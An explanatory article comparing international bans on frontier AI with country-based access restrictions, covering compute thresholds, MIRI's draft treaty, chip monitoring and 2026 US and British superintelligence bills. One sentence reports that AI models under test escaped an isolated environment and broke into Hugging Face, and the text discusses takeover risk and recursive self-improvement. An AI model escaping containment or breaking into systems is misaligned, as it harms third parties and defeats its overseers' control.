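# Banning frontier AI by international agreement, or limiting which countries may have it

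## The two approaches and what each one forbids

Governments can try to limit the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. A development ban forbids everyone it binds from building AI above some threshold, so that nobody has the forbidden system. An access restriction allows the system to exist but denies or rations it by country, nationality or company ownership. Both usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the training runs that would surpass them. Some proposed bans set the threshold higher, at superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

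The choice between the two approaches depends largely on what one thinks the danger is. If the worry is that a hostile government or a criminal would misuse a powerful model, it makes sense to keep the model and the chips away from them and continue building. But the owner's nationality hardly matters if nobody will be able to control the system. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, takes this second view, arguing that export controls "fall far short" because a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives whoever built it. A development ban addresses that danger only if it holds everywhere, and it also gives up whatever good the forbidden systems would have done.

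The question became urgent in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic held back its Mythos model because it could carry out cyberattacks, and the United States government then barred foreign nationals from Mythos and from Fable 5, its scaled-back public version, according to Persuasion. In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited this and incidents at Anthropic and Meta among its grounds for a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. By late September legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills against superintelligence. President Trump, by contrast, declared that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military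 SI*. In November the head of the United Nations urged nations to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews's *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### What a government can control

Chips are the easiest place to start because they are physical and expensive, they come from a short supply chain, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The usual legal tool is export control, a national rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain places or people. American law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export (a "deemed export").

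Both approaches rely on controlling chips, but an export control applies to new sales and can work despite some smuggling. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank), interprets the short-lived American chip rule of January 2025 as an attempt to reduce the surplus computing power that could reach China, by drafters who did not expect to police every data centre. A single unmonitored data centre, if large enough, can break a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would therefore have governments find the chips already sold as well as track new ones.

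Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, so no goods cross a border. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. To close this route, an access restriction has to require data-centre operators to check who their customers are. A ban applies whatever the customer's nationality, so inspectors need to know what the customer is running.

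An access restriction also has to cover model weights, the numbers that hold what a trained model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the weights can be copied like any other very large file, so the restriction has to guard against theft as well as sale. Licensing can't control access once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the system an open-weight model. The January 2025 rule controlled the weights of advanced models but exempted published ones. CSIS thought this would push the countries under the rule's caps towards open models, supplied mainly by China.

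A development ban tries to act earlier, before the weights exist. One reason not to wait, according to Scher and colleagues, is that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to police the running of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive controls.

Most people use AI models through a company's servers, without handling chips or weights, and the company can refuse them by account, location or nationality. Online access to models is therefore the quickest thing to cut off, and the June 2026 order restricted it. Development bans mostly leave this access in place, at least for models already in service.

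The two approaches differ most on research. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes ten times the permitted number of operations would come within a fixed limit in about two years, so a ban that limits operations but not research weakens over time. They would therefore also forbid some research, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea". An access restriction needs this less because it only has to keep one side behind the other, and if published algorithms help both sides, the gap may stay roughly the same.

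In practice a ban also involves restricting access, because some country may refuse to sign. The draft treaty would put export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for states outside it. In an early summary of the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office also lists export controls as one way to prevent superintelligence abroad. So even a ban can create an excluded population, the people of a country that a rule leaves without a technology others have. These people would lack chips, including chips for ordinary uses.

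### Counting operations

Legislators need numbers, and two measures do most of the work. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One can calculate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The speed here is the one that the chips reach in practice, which is well below the manufacturer's maximum. For the usual kind of language model there is also a rule of thumb that starts from the model:

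training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model trains on. For each token, training takes about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations.

The common yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip. Its maximum is close to 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A thousand H100s then do 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Dividing 10^25 by this gives 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, which is 289 days, a little under ten months. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

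| Training compute | With 1,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 operations | 8 years | 29 days |

These estimates are rough because very large clusters run less efficiently, but the orders of magnitude hold. For other chips, one first converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. CSIS counts one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about 2.3 H100s and a GB300 as about 3.8.

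The second measure is total processing performance, or TPP, which United States export controls use to rate a chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. At 16 bits, the H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. At 8 bits, it can perform twice as many operations, but the TPP is the same because each number is half as long. The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher just for working with shorter numbers.

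TPP measures how fast a chip can compute, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Export officials use TPP because they can see the chips but not what the chips will later do. Drafters of bans use training compute. A limit on TPP can be a weak limit on training compute. The January 2025 rule allowed each country in its large middle group a stock of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. If all those chips worked on a single job, they would pass 10^25 operations in six days and 10^26 in about two months. No country would put every chip it has on one training run, but the weakness of the chip limit may be one reason why the rule also confined frontier training to a favoured group of countries.

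Training compute is also an imperfect measure because it leaves out the operations a model performs when it answers, and newer "reasoning" models get some of their ability from those operations.

### Where the line falls

People already use frontier AI at work, so a ban on it would either take away tools they have or stop them from getting the next version. Superintelligence, in the sense used here, has not been built, so banning it would in principle take nothing away from current users. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, relies on this distinction. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he calls for a prohibition that is "not about AI in general" and would allow other development for defence and competitiveness to continue.

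No one can test a system for superintelligence before it is trained, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Drafters who want a rule that inspectors can enforce therefore use training compute as a proxy and set the limit low enough to leave a safety margin, which means the rule also restricts some ordinary AI.

The proposed limits on training compute vary widely, and some are at or below the level of models already in use. The draft treaty forbids new training above 10^24 operations, although its drafters estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines in words, and temporarily pause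 systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. CSIS places GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus, among the leading models of 2023 and 2024, at about that level. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, an earlier Senate bill that would have set up a testing programme but no ban, counted a system as "advanced" only above 10^26. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the lowest and highest of these limits are about four years of progress apart.

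What people lose under a ban depends on which activities it forbids as well as on its numerical threshold. A ban on new training leaves them with the models they have, which slowly go out of date. A ban on deployment also holds back models that companies have finished but not released. A ban on modification can also stop companies from updating models already in use. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the American bill would, during its pause, forbid anyone to train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples), or to deploy an unreleased one. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, says that existing chatbots would not automatically disappear and that the likely effect is slower releases. That seems right but incomplete, because under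 the wording The Standard gives, the maker of a covered chatbot might be unable to update it.

Definitions in words can also set a higher or lower threshold. The sponsors' early summary covered AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to the Associated Press account that the Los Angeles Times carried as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is much closer to what companies already sell. The word "superintelligence" has also begun to be used more loosely. By November 2026, VOA was using "SI" for what it described as "commonly known as artificial intelligence", and a ban on superintelligence in that sense would cover nearly all AI.

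### Four groups of people

People in the countries that build frontier AI, above all the United States and China, have the most money at stake in a development ban. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed ban would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. An access restriction costs the people of the country that imposes it little beyond lost export sales, but it leaves them exposed to whatever risk comes from having the systems in their country.

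The government that has the technology decides which countries count as allies, and a country's access depends largely on that decision. The January 2025 rule gave 18 countries nearly free access to chips, but CSIS found that the list left out Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania despite their support for American security policy. The criterion in the June 2026 order was nationality.

The choice of approach matters most for people in countries that are rivals of the United States, because access restrictions exist largely to hold those countries back. China develops its own AI, so its people still get frontier AI, but later or in a weaker form. The United States has also licensed some chip sales to China, such as Nvidia's H200. Russia, Iran and North Korea face the same restrictions with much smaller AI industries of their own. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, China would join the United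 States on the governing council and accept the same limits.

Poor countries with few chips are easy to overlook because the most prominent rules barely affect them. The January 2025 rule put Yemen in the same group as India, Israel and Switzerland, with the same chip cap. CSIS estimated that buying H100s up to that cap would cost roughly $1.25 billion, so the cap means little in a country that was never going to spend that much. People there who use advanced AI mostly reach it over the internet, on servers abroad, so restricting who may log in can hurt them far more than restricting who may buy chips. A development ban would leave them the models they can reach now but deny them later ones, which they might have come to rely on for help that people in richer countries get from doctors and teachers.

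## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a development ban is a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Earlier that year, two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The treaty has fifteen articles and would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which the drafters think could take decades. The drafters argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so one can support the treaty without sharing the book's certainty.

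The treaty's drafters want a global ban because they think a national one would delay development only briefly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The plan therefore starts with a coalition led by those two countries, which would persuade or press nearly all other states to join.

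The idea of capping training compute predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed forbidding AI systems that took more than 10^24 operations to train and regulating those above 10^21. But it relied on states to report their own hardware and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Most of MIRI's additions concern how governments would detect cheating by others. The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries an earlier version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has nearly the same limits but a very different governing body.

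### The limits on training

The November draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Nothing |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 | Forbidden |

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a model with 7 billion weights reaches 10^22 operations after about 240 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion weights reaches 10^24 after about 2.4 trillion. Hobbyists would stay in the free band, but well-equipped university groups and start-ups often wouldn't.

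A developer in the middle band has to submit its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing, so a university in Brazil could train such a model only if both governments agreed. The inspectors could also demand changes to the run, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site made approval easier by letting the developer go ahead if the agency neither answered within 30 days nor asked for more time.

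The 10^23 limit deals mainly with models that already exist. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall published weights, so Scher and colleagues settle for stopping anyone from improving these models much. The technical body could also make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

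The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". To make this definition usable, it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build one. A company that trained an oversized model to improve its translation service would therefore legally count as trying to build superintelligence, and the draft lets governments use force against such attempts.

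### Why sixteen chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are. The draft would therefore require governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast cables connect them.

A set of exactly 16 H100s stays just outside. How long would it need to reach the forbidden 10^24? The drafters make assumptions that favour the cheat. The chips work with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and they reach half of that speed in practice:

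16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Training the model would take five years with 16-bit numbers and 40% efficiency. Few people would tie up half a million dollars' worth of chips for that long to make a model no better than those they can already download.

The lower limits are easier to reach. The same cluster of 16 chips passes 10^22 operations in about a week, which the drafters accept because models of that size have so far been harmless. But it passes 10^23, the limit on improving existing models, in about ten weeks, so someone could break that limit without owning a cluster that inspectors monitor. The cluster's small memory would make this harder with the largest models, but not with the many smaller ones.

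The estimate that 16 chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations also assumes that algorithms don't improve. If they kept improving threefold a year, then two years from now a developer could match the capability that takes 10^24 operations today with a ninth as many, and 16 chips could perform those in under three months. After four years, they would need nine days. The coalition could respond by lowering the 16-chip line, but eventually it would have to monitor consumer computers, which the drafters doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

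Some critics already find the 16-H100 limit needlessly strict. The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 16 H100s roughly a thousand years. One suggestion was to allow 64. But the chip limit is meant to enforce the draft's limit on training, which is 500 times lower than what those runs used, and 64 H100s would reach it in six months.

### Finding the chips and watching them

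Each member would have 120 days to locate all its registrable clusters and bring them into declared facilities. After that, it would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had confirmed their destruction, so that nobody could write off chips and keep them. Private owners would keep ownership of their clusters. Large data centres would mostly stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely.

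How easily a cluster can be detected depends on its size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect the building, its heat and its power lines. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be difficult. To find these small clusters, police would have to rely on sales records, informers and sting operations.

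The draft treaty's timetable puts clusters of more than 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The search for the rest would take about two years, much longer than the 120-day deadline allows. Even if owners appeared to meet the deadline, nobody could confirm for much of the first two years that all of them had.

The treaty looks weakest in its early months. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days, and a cluster of 100 could reach it in about four months. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, many of which may not be in any official records. A secret run slightly past the limit wouldn't produce superintelligence, because companies have already gone far past it without doing so. The gap between the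 legal limit and the dangerous level gives inspectors some time, but nobody knows how much.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. Under the draft, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition could cap total production. China's own chip industry makes tracking somewhat harder, although China would be a member of the coalition.

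Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. They could also connect the chips with slow cables. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so they could still answer users' questions but couldn't easily train anything large. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that could report reliably on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but the drafters cite an estimate that the technology needs another two to five years.

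A member that suspects another of hiding a site can request a challenge inspection at short notice, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. However, the request needs the consent of both the United States and China, the two countries most able to run a secret project, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site required only a majority of a 15-member council. MIRI's later version relies more on the two countries' spies, and has each country run its own verification effort with full access to the technical body's data. It also asks members to offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might well expose a large project, but they are weaker than a right of entry.

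### The limits on research

Because better algorithms can make up for missing chips, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. A research division would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

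The earlier text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and anything that made frontier methods more efficient to use. The November version restricts only work that would "materially" advance superintelligence or undermine verification. This allows more harmless research but leaves more to the judgement of the research division.

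To enforce these rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people would need monitoring. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the number of people critical to frontier work is probably in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

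If AI methods improved steadily, the coalition would have time to lower its limits, but a single large discovery might not leave it enough time. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once.

This sort of control has precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment it is created, even when a private person works it out. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave the country's weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge. Both concerned a narrower field than AI, with far fewer commercial users.

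### Who decides, and how the halt could end

An Executive Council would run the agreement, initially with only the United States and China as members. It could act only if both agreed, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and propose amendments, but not vote on them. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed.

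The two earlier drafts would have spread power more widely:

| | 2023 draft | Draft on the book's website | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden above | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Oversight begins at | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Existing models above the limit | Possession and use forbidden | Use may continue | Use may continue |
| Chips to declare | "Large concentrations" | Clusters above 16 H100s | Clusters above 16 H100s |
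| Governing body | Annual conference; agency to be negotiated | 15-member council, majority vote | United States and China, by consensus |

The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site would have given five of the 15 council seats to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and let all member countries elect the other ten. No country would have had a veto. A medium-sized country would surely prefer that arrangement, but the later version has a better chance of attracting the United States and China, and neither version could work without them.

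The agreement has no end date, and its articles set no conditions for ending the halt. The two council members could agree to raise the limits. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, should first have a record of several years of solving problems, and that experts should agree its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

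None of this would bind the council. Either government could keep the halt in place worldwide by refusing to lift it, and the two together could lift it without asking anyone else. The text also wouldn't prevent them from amending the rules in their own favour. Miotti had proposed letting an international agency end the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely. That condition is also vague, but it does specify who must show what.

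### What happens to states that stay outside

Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. They would need the technical body's authorisation to sell those countries other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. It does not ban these sales, but a coalition could delay them to put pressure on a country.

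People in such a country could still use AI models over the internet, and its companies could rent monitored chips abroad. Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off both "if need be". Cutting off the models would restrict ordinary people as well as the government and its data centres.

The draft also lets any member take what it calls protective actions to stop a state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is "credible evidence" that the state is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The member should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. After that it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It must limit harm to civilians, take no territory, and publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews the action, but the member doesn't need permission beforehand.

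The drafters cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are legal. The draft relies on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not obviously an armed attack. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise and might have nuclear weapons. The drafters reply that the threat of force has to be explicit to deter governments that see superintelligence as a prize. That is a fair point if they are right about the danger, although evidence about activity inside a data centre is easy to misread.

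A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The drafters recognise that a determined government might ignore these requirements, much as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

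Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The proposal is to copy Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This development ban therefore contains an access restriction. In some ways it is harsher than the export controls the United States has used so far, since it could cover ordinary processors and has armed force behind it. It would apply even to people who disagreed with their government's refusal to sign. But any government could leave the restricted group by joining the coalition, and its chip purchases would then be approved by default. An Iranian or a Russian can do nothing comparable about an American rule that depends on nationality.

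Countries that joined the treaty would still not be equal. Any transfer of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent, so either country could stop another member from building a chip industry. Companies that trained models far above 10^24 operations before the agreement could also keep running and selling them, while nobody else could lawfully train a rival. The halt would therefore keep American and Chinese companies in the lead. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, because anyone with enough registered chips would be allowed to run them.

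### What members' people would keep

Little would change at first for ordinary users in member countries. Chat services could keep running on their existing models, and Scher and colleagues say this is why they chose to monitor chips instead of destroying them. Destroying them would have made cheating much slower, since a government would first have had to rebuild a chip industry, but it would also have ended the services people use now. Miotti proposed a stricter rule, under which states would prohibit the "possession and use" of systems above the limit as well as their development. Today, that would shut down the leading models.

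New narrow tools could also appear, for instance a model that reads medical scans, but better general-purpose models would not.

A country without large data centres would have almost nothing to register. It would pay nothing towards the coalition's regular budget, which the council members fund. It could buy chips or rent them abroad, and its people could use foreign models online. But under the articles, no company has to serve that country or charge a price its people can afford, and governments gain no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees.

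MIRI's drafters mention access to AI infrastructure as a benefit that could attract members, and suggest pooling resources as one step towards an agreement, but the agreement itself requires neither. Miotti's draft had a short article committing states to work towards spreading the benefits of safe AI worldwide. It set no amounts or deadlines, but poor countries could have appealed to it. MIRI's version preserves the access people have when it comes into force but does not require states to extend it, so it would not help a village clinic without a phone connection get a chatbot.

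### Earlier bans that applied to everyone

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the best-known precedent for a ban that applies equally to all members. It forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear ones. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed text. Members instead exchange information under measures that, as Scher and colleagues note, are not binding.

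Biological weapons are hard to police partly because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and it needn't be large. Frontier training is easier to detect, but the treaty's limits on research would be harder to enforce. A small group testing an idea on ordinary computers could be hidden much as a small weapons laboratory can, so that part of the ban could fail as the ban on biological weapons did.

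The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 is more encouraging. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. MIRI's draft takes its challenge inspections from this convention. Yet in the convention's first 25 years no member requested one, even when governments accused each other of cheating, so the right to request one may be more useful as a threat than when exercised.

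Scher and colleagues caution that precedents show a mechanism is politically possible, not that it will work. An AI ban would also have to work better than the treaties it is modeled on. Arms treaties can survive some cheating, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was useful even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. But by the drafters' reasoning, a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

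### Doubts and objections

The drafters call their numbers guesses. They believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that delay could ruin it. During a delay, more chips would spread, governments might build secret data centres, and newer methods might produce more capable models with less training. The drafters wrote this in 2025, and companies have trained much stronger models since. If those models can do a substantial part of AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do, and the drafters say such monitoring might become impossible.

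They also admit that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips in known places and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because an obedient superintelligence could leave power with one to ten people. This argument will persuade those who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but someone who thinks it is a century away would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

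Other critics share the fear of superintelligence but think the draft has no plan for ending the halt. Many of them favour a controlled takeoff, in which governments take charge of AI development and proceed slowly. They would use the most capable models that people can still control to do alignment research. They argue that a halt with research limits takes away the tools and experiments that might make it safe to end, and that decades of thinking time are worth less without them.

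Supporters of the draft reply that the council can approve further development whenever researchers make a credible case that it is safe, and that criteria set now would be falsely precise. Alignment researchers could ask for an exception if they needed more computing power. Scher and colleagues add that early systems capable of solving the hard problems may already be too dangerous to trust with that work.

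The reply answers the charge that the halt could never end, but it includes little of a plan for ending it. The November draft creates no alignment research programme, and it would be hard to base one on an exception that either of two rival governments can veto. Miotti's agency would have done the research itself, and the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site at least invited voluntary contributions for such research. Adding a funded programme under international supervision would meet part of the objection without changing the limits on everyone else.

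Another objection is that the research rules in effect let a committee decide what counts as research towards superintelligence, and scientists must accept its decision. The drafters say they want the restrictions to be narrow, but much useful AI work consists of making general methods better or more efficient, and they have no settled test for distinguishing that work from research towards superintelligence.

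A long halt may also be unstable. Advocates of a controlled takeoff report that similar agreements often break down in war games, and each extra decade gives another government the chance to leave. The drafters expect few governments to try, because members would keep their chips and outsiders would face sanctions or worse. They assume leaders will be seriously afraid of superintelligence by the time they sign. That fear could fade if the halt succeeded and nothing terrible happened for 20 years.

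The draft treaty also leaves open how leaders would come to sign it. Scher and colleagues say the political will doesn't exist, and they sketch a series of smaller steps that might build it. In the first step, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. They would also begin tracking chips and paying for research on verification, while leaving their companies free to train whatever they liked.

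## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In October 2025, before MIRI published its draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangers from new technology, released a much shorter statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition was to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement did not include a threshold, inspectors or penalties, as a bill would have to. Leaving these out probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign.

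In September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced his own bill on 8 September.

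### What the American bill would ban

The bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. A company therefore couldn't legally publish the weights of a superintelligent system, and nobody in the United States could legally download them.

A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance across most domains, or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, a test close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A system that was poor at most human work but very good at designing viruses could be illegal under the second test, although few people would call it superintelligent.

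Sanders and Casar had narrowed the first test. In the early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it covered even AI that only matched people. They also changed "a broad range" of domains to "most" in the release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

That change could decide whether the ban covers models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, Axios reported. If Brockman was right, Astra arguably met the first definition, and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction. Under the later wording, OpenAI could argue that the ban doesn't cover Astra because the model only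 matches humans and doesn't exceed them.

The bill also covers some abilities short of superintelligence. Casar told reporters that it targeted "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, and that it would forbid using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Few companies would defend the weapons work, but the rule on self-improvement could affect them much more, because their engineers already use AI models to write code and run experiments. Someone would have to decide how much of that work people must still do.

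### The pause and the new department

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause work on systems that take 10^25 operations or more to train. As an illustration of who this would affect, suppose that a developer rents H100 chips at $2 an hour and gets 4 × 10^14 operations per second from each:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

7 million × $2 = $14 million

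Experiments, staff and data would add to the cost, but many start-ups can raise that much, so the pause would apply to them as well as to the largest companies. Most university groups would stay below the threshold.

The pause has no fixed end date. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That seems likely to take a year or more, because the department would have to hire most of its experts, often in competition with the companies it regulated. The Department of Homeland Security was quicker to set up because it took over existing offices. Congress created it in November 2002, and most of its agencies had joined it by the following March.

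The president would also have a lot of influence over the length of the pause, because he nominates the heads of departments. He could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who favoured light rules. The advisory board of AI experts that the sponsors want would make either tactic more embarrassing, but it would have no power to prevent them.

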